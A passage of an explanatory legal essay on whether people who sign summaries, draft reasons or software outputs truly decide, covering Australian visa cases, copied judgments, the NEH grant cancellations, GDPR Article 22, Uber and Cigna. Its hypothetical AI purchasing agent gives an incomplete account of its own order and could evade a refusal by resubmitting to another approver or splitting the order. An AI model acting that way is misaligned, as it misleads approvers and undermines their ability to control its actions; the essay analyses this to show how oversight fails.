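The High Court's rule is easier for judges to apply, since they can compare a summary with its sources but cannot measure how moving a letter would have been. It gives less protection to someone whose best hope is that their letter will move the minister. A minister who reads only the summary also cannot know whether it meets the condition that makes relying on it lawful. A court can find out later, but only if the person affected sues.

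The main judgment also makes the earlier authority seem clearer than it was. It quotes Justice Kiefel's remark in *Tickner v Chapman*, the heritage case, that a minister need not personally read each representation. It does not mention her statement two pages earlier that "a mere summary" could not be enough, because the minister would then be considering somebody else's view. The law in *Tickner* expressly required the minister to consider the representations attached to a report, which may explain the difference.

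Australian courts attach three qualifications to the use of summaries, which the High Court repeated from *Carrascalao*:

- If a summary is materially deficient, a court may infer that the minister did not make the decision properly.
- A summary may be unsuitable for an argument, as opposed to a fact, if shortening the argument takes away its force.
- If the summary advises the minister to look at a particular document, he must at least consider whether to do so.

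The second of these is the hardest to apply. An official can shorten a statement that a man has children in Australia to one line with little loss, but shortening his account of what would happen to them elsewhere may lose a great deal. Mr McQueen, whose parents were of different races, feared that his children would face the racism in the United States that he had faced as a boy. The draft reasons gave this a full paragraph, including how isolated he had felt, so they probably conveyed his argument. A summary cannot convey some other material at all. In *Tickner*, Chief Justice Black gave the example of representations that made their point with photographs, which a minister has to see.

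### Signing reasons that somebody else wrote

A summary describes the case, whereas draft reasons justify deciding it a particular way. Australian law lets a minister sign a draft written by his staff if it states the reasons he actually had, as the High Court confirmed in *Viane* (2021).

Mr McQueen's lawyers argued that the draft could not have stated the minister's reasons, because his staff wrote it before he had looked at the case, and the instructions in the binder were to choose an outcome before turning to the draft. The trial judge rejected this argument because a detailed government policy broadly indicated what the minister might take into account, so experienced staff could well draft reasons that matched his own. The minister could also have read the draft after deciding and found that he agreed with it. The judge gave no weight to the lack of a draft for the opposite outcome,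 since the law required written reasons only for a refusal.

In *Folau*, a 2017 case, an earlier minister admitted that in every decision of this kind from taking office until March 2016, he had signed reasons drafted by somebody else and had never asked for a change. The judges found this troubling but upheld the decision because he had also signed statements that the decision and the reasons were his own. Like a high approval rate, an unbroken run of unchanged drafts is consistent with both a minister who signs anything and a minister whose staff know what he wants. But the statements that outweighed it came in the same set of papers for signature, and *McQueen* shows that a minister can sign an equally plain statement that is inaccurate.

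Judges have described limits to this practice, mostly in cases where nobody had crossed them. Justice Allsop said in 2004 that a minister who signs a draft without considering it, because its author is reliable, may not have made the decision at all. Justice Mortimer, who later sat on the *McQueen* appeal, warned in 2019 that a minister who works from drafts may be persuaded by his officers' reasoning instead of by the person's case. At some point, she said, he is delegating the decision. However, if a minister signs reasons that were not really his, the decision does not automatically fail, because he may have decided properly and then given a false account of why.

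### Judges who copy the winning side

In *McQueen*, someone who worked for the decision-maker wrote the summary. But judges sometimes adopt text from a lawyer who is paid to win the case. US courts often ask the winning side to draft findings of fact, and some judges have signed these drafts word for word.

Appeals courts disliked the practice. In *Ramey Construction Company Inc*, one said that it could not reject copied findings outright but would read them with "a more critical eye". It quoted Judge Jerome Frank's 1942 observation that a strong impression of the facts often gives way when a judge tries to put it on paper, a step that copying skips. The Eighth Circuit likewise warned in *Jones v. International Paper Company* that a judge is more likely to overlook important evidence when the findings do not come from the judge's own analysis.

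The US Supreme Court was more tolerant in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, NC* (1985). Phyllis Anderson had sued the city for hiring a man instead of her. The trial judge decided in her favor, set out his main conclusions in a memorandum and asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings consistent with it. He gave the city a chance to object, and it did. His final findings differed considerably from the draft, and the Supreme Court accepted them as his own considered conclusions. It added that even findings copied word for word belong to the court that adopts them, and that an appeals court may reverse them only if they are clearly erroneous.

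LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) quotes the Supreme Court acknowledging that lawyers who know they have won may overreach and exaggerate. The procedure in *Anderson* gave some protection against this. The judge had committed himself to his own outline before he saw the draft, so he could compare the two, and the city had a strong incentive to point out anything the draft left out.

Canada's leading case, *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2013, involved much more copying. A mother sued over a birth that left her son with brain damage, and the trial judge found three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable and awarded $4 million. According to Mondaq's *Cojocaru v British Columbia Women's Hospital*, the judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs of his judgment almost word for word from the plaintiffs'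 submissions, without saying so. A majority of the provincial appeal court ordered a new trial.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Canadian law presumes that judges decide independently and impartially, and copying alone does not rebut that presumption, even if the judge does not name the source. To set a judgment aside on this ground, the losing side must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not think about the issues and decide them independently. Very extensive copying might be enough in some cases, but usually the losing side must show something more.

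The trial judge left some evidence of thought. He wrote 47 paragraphs himself, including some of his conclusions, and according to the University of Hong Kong's account of the case, he did not accept everything the plaintiffs submitted. Selective copying is good evidence that he read the submissions, because he had to distinguish what he rejected from the rest. It doesn't show that he read the accepted parts with the same care.

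The presumption did not make the judge's conclusions right, either. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013) reports that the Supreme Court then examined the merits and left only one of the five defendants liable. A court can accept that a judge made a decision and still find most of it mistaken.

### Three questions for an order of toner

These cases suggest three questions to ask when someone signs a text that somebody else wrote: whether it states the signer's actual reasons, whether it leaves out anything material, and whether the signer could have consulted the sources behind it. No court has combined the cases into a single test.

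The cases on draft reasons support the first question, and *Peko-Wallsend* supports the second. The third has less support as a legal requirement. In *McQueen*, the documents were in the same binder as the summary, which included references showing where to find each point, but Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones would have upheld the minister's decision even if he had never considered opening them. The minister in *Tickner* lost. He was in Sydney while most of some 400 representations were in his Canberra office, and an adviser who had not read them all told him that a report reflected them. In practice the third question matters a great deal, because a signer who suspects that something is missing can do little about it without the sources.

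Applying these questions to an AI agent is only an analogy. The person who approves the purchasing agent's orders gets her authority from her employer, not a statute, and nobody outside the company has a legal right to her careful consideration. If she approves an order without thinking, the company will usually still have to pay for it.

Suppose the agent asks to buy 40 boxes of toner for $3,200. It explains that stock is below the reorder level and that this is the lowest of three offers. Both statements are true, but the agent also ordered 40 boxes yesterday, and the stock record does not include them until they arrive.

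The omission is clearly material, because the approver would have refused the order had she known about it. She does not generally need the full text of the three offers, but one of them might matter if a more expensive supplier had explained that its cartridges print twice as many pages. The words "lowest of three offers" would then have left out the supplier's argument and compared only prices, which is the kind of loss the Australian courts warn about.

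If she clicks approve, the company's records may suggest that she accepted the agent's two reasons. But she may have approved the order because small orders never cause trouble, in which case the explanation on file is the agent's, not hers. If, like the judge in *Anderson*, she had first decided what would justify buying toner, she would have looked for the quantity already on order and noticed that the request did not give it.

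She could fill the gap in a few seconds if she had access to the list of outstanding orders, which shows yesterday's purchase. If she can see only the agent's explanation, spending another ten minutes on it will not help her.

The agent is also a less reliable source than the department in *McQueen*, because it wrote the summary of its own proposed purchase. In this it resembles Ms Anderson's lawyer, except that no opponent answers it. The summary can mislead even if the agent isn't trying to mislead anyone. If the agent missed yesterday's order when it decided to buy, it will probably miss it again when it explains the purchase, so the explanation will seem complete when the approver most needs to know what is missing. The missing fact has to come from somewhere else, such as a separate program that takes outstanding orders directly from the purchasing database and shows them beside the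 request.

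## Whether the person who signed was able to refuse

Even an approver who has read everything is not a check if the action will go ahead whatever she answers. Michael McDonald was roughly in that position in April 2025, as acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. More than 1,400 people and institutions received notices in his name cancelling their grants, which were worth over $100 million in total. Scholarly associations, writers and researchers sued in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that McDonald had not made the decision.

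### A list the acting chair could not change

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated how closely each grant awarded under President Biden related to DEI and similar subjects. In March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over the review. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a presidential office that sought to cut federal spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or on grants before.

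Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted short descriptions from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be yes or no, with a reason, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT would interpret it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

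The words "at all" in a question encourage a yes answer. ChatGPT answered yes for projects to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany, produce an edition of the surviving laws of classical Rome, and digitize old Boston Pops recordings, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion.

The government later suggested that any bias in these classifications was ChatGPT's and not its own. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but nobody could identify a grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. He defended several answers when lawyers asked him about them, so he may have agreed with some at the time, but there was no sign that he had checked them.

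The lists McDonald received marked each grant yes or no and gave a "DEI Rationale". Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the rationales, and he later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the job. On March 31 Fox wrote to him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would "prefer that you remain on our side". Cavanaugh admitted in testimony that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

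McDonald objected the next day, writing that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. But he added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the notices, typed McDonald's signature at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency. The cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 from the Biden years were left in place.

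McDonald had evidently read at least some of the list, and he had noticed some of its worst errors, so he did better than the ministers and tax officers who signed without reading. His signature was still a rubber stamp, because the notices would have gone out whatever he thought of them.

### Why his signature did not count

The government argued that McDonald had made the decision on DOGE's advice. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". If so, DOGE's role would have been much easier to defend, since the head of an agency may take advice.

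McMahon looked first at who had the power to decide. Congress gave authority over NEH grants to its chairperson, and the rules on what happens when a grant goes wrong also name the chairperson. No statute gives DOGE any power over these grants. An executive order cannot create power that Congress has withheld, and the president did not try to create it. His orders told agency heads to review grants with DOGE's advice. In another case, the government had assured the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

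She then asked who had made the decision. DOGE had drawn up the final lists, overruled McDonald's objections, added more grants shortly before the notices went out, and sent the notices itself. McDonald could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones. For example, he did not know why it had kept a grant for new entries in an encyclopedia of Virginia. In the judge's view, someone who cannot explain such choices did not make them. McDonald had decided only to let DOGE use his name, which she called a "fig leaf". His signature could not turn DOGE's decision into the agency's, so the cancellations had no legal effect.

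McDonald thought about at least some of the grants, but people without the power to cancel them made the decision. The failure in *Carrascalao* was different because the minister had the power to cancel the visas but did not give the cases real thought.

The most debatable step is the rejection of McDonald's testimony. McMahon ruled without a trial, which a US judge may do only if the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about the important facts. She held that his emails and other documents contradicted his testimony so plainly that it could not create such a dispute. But an official who had chosen to defer could also say "it's your decision". McDonald testified that he understood the aim was to start with "a clean slate", and he may have been content to go along with ending the many grants he never tried to save. That does not explain the grants he asked DOGE to spare. The judge did not treat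 the two groups separately, because the same people had controlled the whole list.

Besides ruling on authority, she held that the cancellations violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment. Those violations would have remained even if McDonald had personally chosen which grants to cancel, so an appeals court could uphold the result without deciding the legal effect of his signature. The government appealed on July 6, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page by a legal advocacy group, describes the appeal as still pending.

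The plaintiffs could not have proved any of this from the notices, which looked like ordinary decisions by the head of an agency. In July 2025, before they had obtained internal documents, McMahon found that they had not shown they were likely to win on the question of authority. The government had at first produced 27 documents, none of which explained who had selected the grants or how. After she ordered a proper search, it produced about 3,700 more, and the witnesses had to testify. (Some evidence may still be missing, since the plaintiffs complained of deleted Signal messages, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.)

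### Agreeing with the experts nine times in ten

The chairs of the NEH have nearly always followed other people's recommendations. Panels of outside scholars review each grant application first, followed by the agency's staff and then the National Council on the Humanities, which has 26 private members with a record in the field. The chair decides last. Adam Wolfson, who has also served as acting chair, testified that chairs accept the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trust the process behind them. McMahon described this practice without criticizing it.

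This practice differs from what happened in 2025 for reasons other than the percentage. Congress had told the chair to obtain the council's advice, but had not told anyone to obey DOGE. The chair also knew who had read the applications and in what order. Most importantly, when a chair disagreed with the council, the chair's view prevailed. The law does not oblige the chair to follow the council's advice, and chairs evidently did not follow it in the remaining cases, fewer than one in ten.

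The chairs could refuse, but they may not have examined every application closely. A chair who trusted three earlier rounds of review may have read very little and approved by habit, in which case the final signature probably caught few mistakes. Still, a chair who suspected a mistake could have stopped the grant, whereas McDonald pointed out mistakes and the cancellations went ahead.

### Acting under dictation

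English courts have long held that an official with the power to decide must not let someone else dictate the answer. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig sand and gravel on good farmland. The local authority refused permission, and the company appealed to the housing minister. The agriculture minister objected, and the housing minister dismissed the appeal, explaining that his policy was not to release such land unless the agriculture minister had no objection.

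Justice Willis quashed the decision. The housing minister could have a policy and give his colleague's opinion a great deal of weight, but this policy let the colleague's objection settle the matter, so the wrong minister had decided the appeal.

The housing minister had limited his own freedom to decide without pressure from anyone, which makes *Lavender* a useful companion to the NEH case. An approver can be free to refuse, both formally and in practice, and give up that freedom by adopting a rule such as "if finance has cleared it, I approve it". Such rules save time, and following one is sensible if finance is usually right. But the approver then adds nothing to finance's check, so a company that counts both as reviewers is counting the same review twice.

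An official may be able to satisfy this rule with one well-chosen sentence. If the housing minister had written that he nearly always followed his colleague but had considered whether this farm was an exception, a court would probably have upheld his decision.

### When the power to refuse was enough

The US Supreme Court accepted a much more passive kind of approval in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Every quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate they pay. It relies on financial projections from the private nonprofit company that administers the fund, and under FCC rules the projections count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days.

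Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued in part that the FCC had handed government power to a private company. The FCC hardly ever changed the company's figures, so the group considered its approval a formality. An appeals court found the arrangement unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed 6–3. It held that the company was subordinate to the FCC, which appoints its board, approves its budget and writes the rules it must apply. The company may not make policy, and the FCC can revise its projections. The Court relied on a 1940 decision that let private boards propose coal prices because a public commission had the final say.

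The majority was deciding whether the FCC had kept control, so it did not need to find that someone at the FCC had checked the sums in any particular quarter. DOGE's relationship to McDonald was the reverse, since the supposed adviser could overrule the official. The company's work, applying detailed accounting rules to costs and revenues, also left far less room for judgment than deciding whether a history of the plastics industry counts as DEI.

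However, an arrangement that satisfies the Constitution may still be useless as a safeguard. If the purchasing agent's orders went out unless someone objected within an hour, the company would keep its power to refuse, but an approver on holiday would approve every order by not objecting.

### A free decision built on a biased report

Someone with full authority and freedom to refuse can still end up carrying out another person's plan. US employment lawyers call this "cat's paw" liability, after a fable in which a cat burns its paws pulling chestnuts out of a fire for the monkey that talked it into doing so.

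The leading case is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist, and his two supervisors resented the time his military duties took. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had broken its terms. Linda Buck, the head of human resources, looked through his personnel file and fired him. Staub protested that the first supervisor had invented the reason for the warning out of hostility to his service. Buck stood by her decision without discussing this with that supervisor.

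No one claimed that Buck herself was biased. An appeals court ruled for the hospital because she had looked into the matter and not relied entirely on the supervisors. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an employer is liable under the law that protects reservists if a supervisor, out of hostility to military service, does something meant to get an employee punished, and that act is a sufficiently direct cause of the punishment. Even after a later review, the biased report is still one of the causes if the reviewer takes it into account without establishing that the firing was justified apart from it.

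The Court was deciding whether the hospital had to pay, and it did not doubt that Buck had fired Staub. But its reasoning explains why a second look often fails to help. The file Buck read contained the warning that Staub was disputing, so she could not tell from it whether the warning was honest. An approver has the same problem when checking the purchasing agent's order against a stock report that the same agent compiled.

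### Refusals that change nothing

The courts in these cases looked for legal authority to decide, practical freedom to refuse, knowledge of where the recommendation came from, and an independent basis for agreeing with it, but none required all four. Authority was central to the NEH ruling, and McDonald's lack of freedom to refuse helped prove that someone else had exercised that authority. In *Consumers' Research*, the FCC's continuing control was enough. The need for an independent basis comes from *Staub*, where it affected who was liable rather than whether the decision was valid.

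Knowledge of the source has the weakest legal support. McMahon recorded that McDonald did not know about ChatGPT, but DOGE would have lacked authority even if he had known. Knowing could still have helped him a good deal in practice, because the lists gave a one-line reason for each grant. Someone who believes a colleague wrote that reason after studying the project will reasonably trust it more than someone who knows that software produced it in answer to a leading question.

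Freedom to refuse is the easiest of the four for a company to promise and then take away. Suppose the purchasing agent's approver refuses the second order of toner. An hour later the operations manager releases it, as he has every other order she refused this quarter. Some of those reversals may have been right, since approvers sometimes refuse good orders. But if he reverses every refusal, she has no more control over the orders than McDonald had over the grants, and she will probably soon stop objecting.

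The agent can also get around a refusal without a manager's involvement. It might send the refused order to the other approver, or split it into two orders of 20 boxes that each look routine. The toner would then arrive despite the first approver's recorded refusal. The company would discover this only if it compared the refused requests with what the agent later bought.

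## What the law on automated decisions counts as human involvement

Some laws apply only to fully automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". A company could try to avoid this restriction by having somebody click "confirm" on each of the software's decisions. Regulators and courts have therefore had to say how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

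These laws cover decisions about people, so they don't apply when an agent orders toner. They could apply if the same company used an agent to reject job applicants or close customers' accounts.

### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree, such as refusing a loan. A company may fully automate such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

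The article does not define "solely". The EU's data protection regulators defined it in 2018 guidelines, which courts consult but need not follow. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the guidelines require more than symbolic involvement, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, this person should also consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies a computer's profile of each customer, without influencing the result, does not count as human involvement.

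In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). In March 2026, *Assessment of the first draft* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that the draft compromise from the member states' governments appeared to drop this change.

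### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gives banks a score that predicts whether a person will repay a loan. When a consumer with a bad score asked how it had been calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the rest as a trade secret. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which had to determine who had made the decision, since SCHUFA had produced only the score and a bank had chosen what to do with it.

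The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) held that producing a credit score, as SCHUFA did, is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to lend. The court reasoned that Article 22 would be easy to avoid if only the bank's refusal counted, because SCHUFA's scoring would then be treated as preparation and the consumer would have no rights against the company that knew how the score worked. A low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

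As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU took the banks' heavy reliance on the scores from the German court's description. It did not investigate how bank staff handled applications. This matters because a loan officer who studied every file might also refuse nearly everyone with a low score, if the scores were good. The court did not explain how to tell that officer from one who looks only at the score, or how much reliance counts as "strong".

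This reasoning does stop companies from citing the last person in the chain as proof of human involvement. Suppose an agent scores job applicants from 1 to 100 and a manager rejects everyone below 40. The manager issues each rejection, but under this reasoning the score has probably already determined the outcome. The housing minister in *Lavender* had the same problem when he let a colleague's objection settle every appeal.

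### What Uber could not show

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's review process in April 2023. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, ending their income from the platform, and the drivers wanted an explanation. The court read the GDPR as entitling them to one only if the decisions were fully automated, so it had to determine what Uber's staff had contributed.

Uber argued that its software used dozens of rules to flag suspicious patterns, such as a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time, and that people then decided. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that two members of its risk team made the final decision in each case, under internal protocols that required them to look beyond the software's information. A lower court had accepted Uber's account of this team in 2021 (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

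The appeal court rejected it for three of the drivers. It held that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*. Several facts counted against the company:

- Its own privacy statement said that it used automated decisions to deactivate users it had identified as fraudulent.
- Its messages to the three drivers accused them of fraud in general terms, without saying what they had done.
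- There was no sign that anyone had contacted them or given them a chance to respond before the decision.
- Uber did not explain how the reviewers had affected the outcome.

WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and then decided based on the conversation. The court also mentioned that the team worked in Kraków, though distance alone is weak evidence of how carefully anyone read a file.

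The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which he did not dispute. His message also described the conduct in question. The court found it plausible enough that a person had really intervened.

An interview is better evidence than a protocol because it shows what was done in the driver's case rather than what should be done in every case. But it is not strong evidence of a real decision, since the outcome may already be fixed when the interview takes place. The court did not need to find that the driver's answers could have changed the outcome. Uber would have had a much better case for the other three drivers if it had produced a short note of what each reviewer had checked, or figures showing how often reviewers cleared drivers whom the software had flagged.

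The drivers did better than many of the people who challenged Australian ministers partly because the burden of proof was on Uber. The company lost because it could not show that its staff had thought about the decisions, whereas Mr Chetcuti had to prove that the minister had failed to think, and lost his last case because he could not.

Oddly, the fourth driver got less explanation under the ruling because a person had been involved in the decision. Metikoš criticizes the court's reading of the law for this reason. Software may play a crucial part even when a person formally makes the decision, and whoever is affected still needs to know how the software works.

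Uber was slow to comply, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports a further ruling against it in October 2023, with a penalty of €584,000.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. PPC Land reports that the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber has since stopped it.

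Uber disputes the findings and is appealing. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters its policies include human reviews. The later part of the story, carried by Euronext, adds that Uber denies ever automating a permanent deactivation and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. If the appeal depends on those reviews, Uber will presumably need better evidence of them than it had in 2023.

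### Britain keeps the definition and drops most of the ban

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define meaningful involvement. Companies must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can specify in regulations which cases count as meaningful involvement. Most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions came into force on 5 February 2026, according to RPC's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update*.

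The new law also makes the definition less important. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains that the general ban on fully automated significant decisions now applies only to those that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. A company may let software make other significant decisions if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British lender that adds a token reviewer therefore gains mainly an excuse not to offer these safeguards.

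The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, wrote its existing guidance for the old Article 22. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* says that the restriction applies when there is "no human involvement". On its own, that wording would exempt any decision a person clicked to approve. But the ICO's longer *Automated decision-making and profiling* treats a token gesture as insufficient. A person must weigh up the result before applying it and have discretion to change it. In one of its examples, a manager makes a human decision by issuing a warning for lateness after reviewing data from an automatic clocking-in system.

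### California spells it out

California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions, including those about jobs, housing, loans and health care, have until January 1, 2027 to comply. They must then give people notice, information about how the technology works and, with exceptions, a way to opt out.

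The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, the person must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyze the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
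- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This definition is more useful to someone designing a checkpoint than the word "meaningful", because it lists what the reviewer has to do. A company that gave a recruiter full authority to overrule an agent would still fail to meet it if the recruiter never opened the applications. However, a business that meets the definition falls outside these rules, so it has a strong incentive to claim that its reviewers analyze everything. The regulator first proposed covering some software that only assists a human decision, but narrowed the rules after businesses objected.

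### The EU AI Act starts with the machine

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Article 26 requires the organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

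These rules generally don't require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watchlist, where two qualified people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July delayed them. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, the new date is 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. Article 14 is a good guide to what EU lawmakers want from an overseer, but no court has yet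 had occasion to decide whether a particular overseer met its requirements.

### Health insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

US health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but a doctor usually has to sign the refusal. In 2023 Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed more than 300,000 refusals over two months of 2022. Software had picked out claims for tests or treatments that were not on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. The doctors signed the refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents seen by the journalists. A former Cigna doctor told them that nobody opened the patients' files.

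With an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, some reviews may have been careful, but only a few. At that rate, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If a careful review took only one minute, 100 hours would be enough for 6,000 of them, or 2% of the total.

Patients sued in California in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, relying heavily on this reporting. They alleged that the software had in effect made decisions that their health plans reserved for a medical director, and that Cigna had broken a state rule requiring a thorough, fair and objective investigation of each claim. Cigna answered that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, which sped up payment for routine tests. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from getting care. (A patient may still be left with the bill.)

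In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. He thought a plan's promise of a decision by a medical director could not reasonably mean a decision by an algorithm. At that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had signed without reading or that the 1.2-second figure was correct. In *Bock*, by contrast, the court based its finding of four seconds on the law firm's own computer records.

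Several states have since passed laws on this. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional, competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas went further in 2025 and barred automated systems from making these denials "wholly or partly".

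The Arizona wording most directly addresses the accusations against Cigna, since signing a batch of 50 is not individual review. But the medical director could appear to comply by signing 50 times. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

### What the rules ask of the reviewer

The table compares the rules on five criteria. Authority means the reviewer is entitled to decide, while power to change the result means the outcome changes if she disagrees. The acting chair of the NEH had authority but no power to change the result.

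| Rule | Competence | Authority | Information | Time | Power to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, under the 2018 guidelines | Competent to change the decision | Authorized to change it | All relevant data | Not stated | Must actually influence results |
| UK 2025 Act | Left to the word "meaningful" | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| California privacy rules | Can interpret and use the output | Can make or change the decision | The output and other relevant information | Not stated | Decision must rest on the reviewer's analysis |
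| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent and trained | Has the necessary authority | The system's limits and how to read its output | Not stated | Can disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system |
| California insurance law | Licensed and competent in the clinical issues | Only this person may deny care | Treating doctor's advice, patient's history and circumstances | Not stated | The clinician makes the decision |
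| Arizona insurance law | Medical director | Must review each denial | Cannot rely solely on another's recommendation | Not stated | Must use independent medical judgment |

No rule in the table sets a minimum review time. This is sensible because a fixed number of seconds would be too long for easy cases and too short for hard ones, and reviewers could wait it out. But the time spent did reveal the inadequate review by the minister in *Carrascalao* and the lawyer in *Bock*, and time is much easier to measure than judgment. A company that has to prove its reviewers analyzed each case would benefit from knowing how long they took.

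In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch regulator said that reviewers must have genuine power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land. The second requirement goes a little beyond having authority. Checking it would require someone to find the cases where the algorithm should have been overruled and see whether the reviewers did so.

### Green's objection

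Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks most such rules rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials remain free to overrule the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

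He first argues that people cannot do what these policies ask. In the research he reviews, people often follow bad advice from an algorithm, and when they overrule it, they are often wrong to do so. Telling them to use their judgment, or explaining the algorithm to them, has not reliably helped.

The second argument depends on the first. If reviewers cannot catch the errors, a rule requiring them makes a flawed system look safe. An agency can buy software it would otherwise struggle to defend, on the grounds that a person will always make the final decision. When the software causes harm, that person takes the blame instead of whoever chose the software.

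Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before it could go ahead. The public could then examine the agency's case. These requirements would be considerably more demanding than any of the rules in the table.

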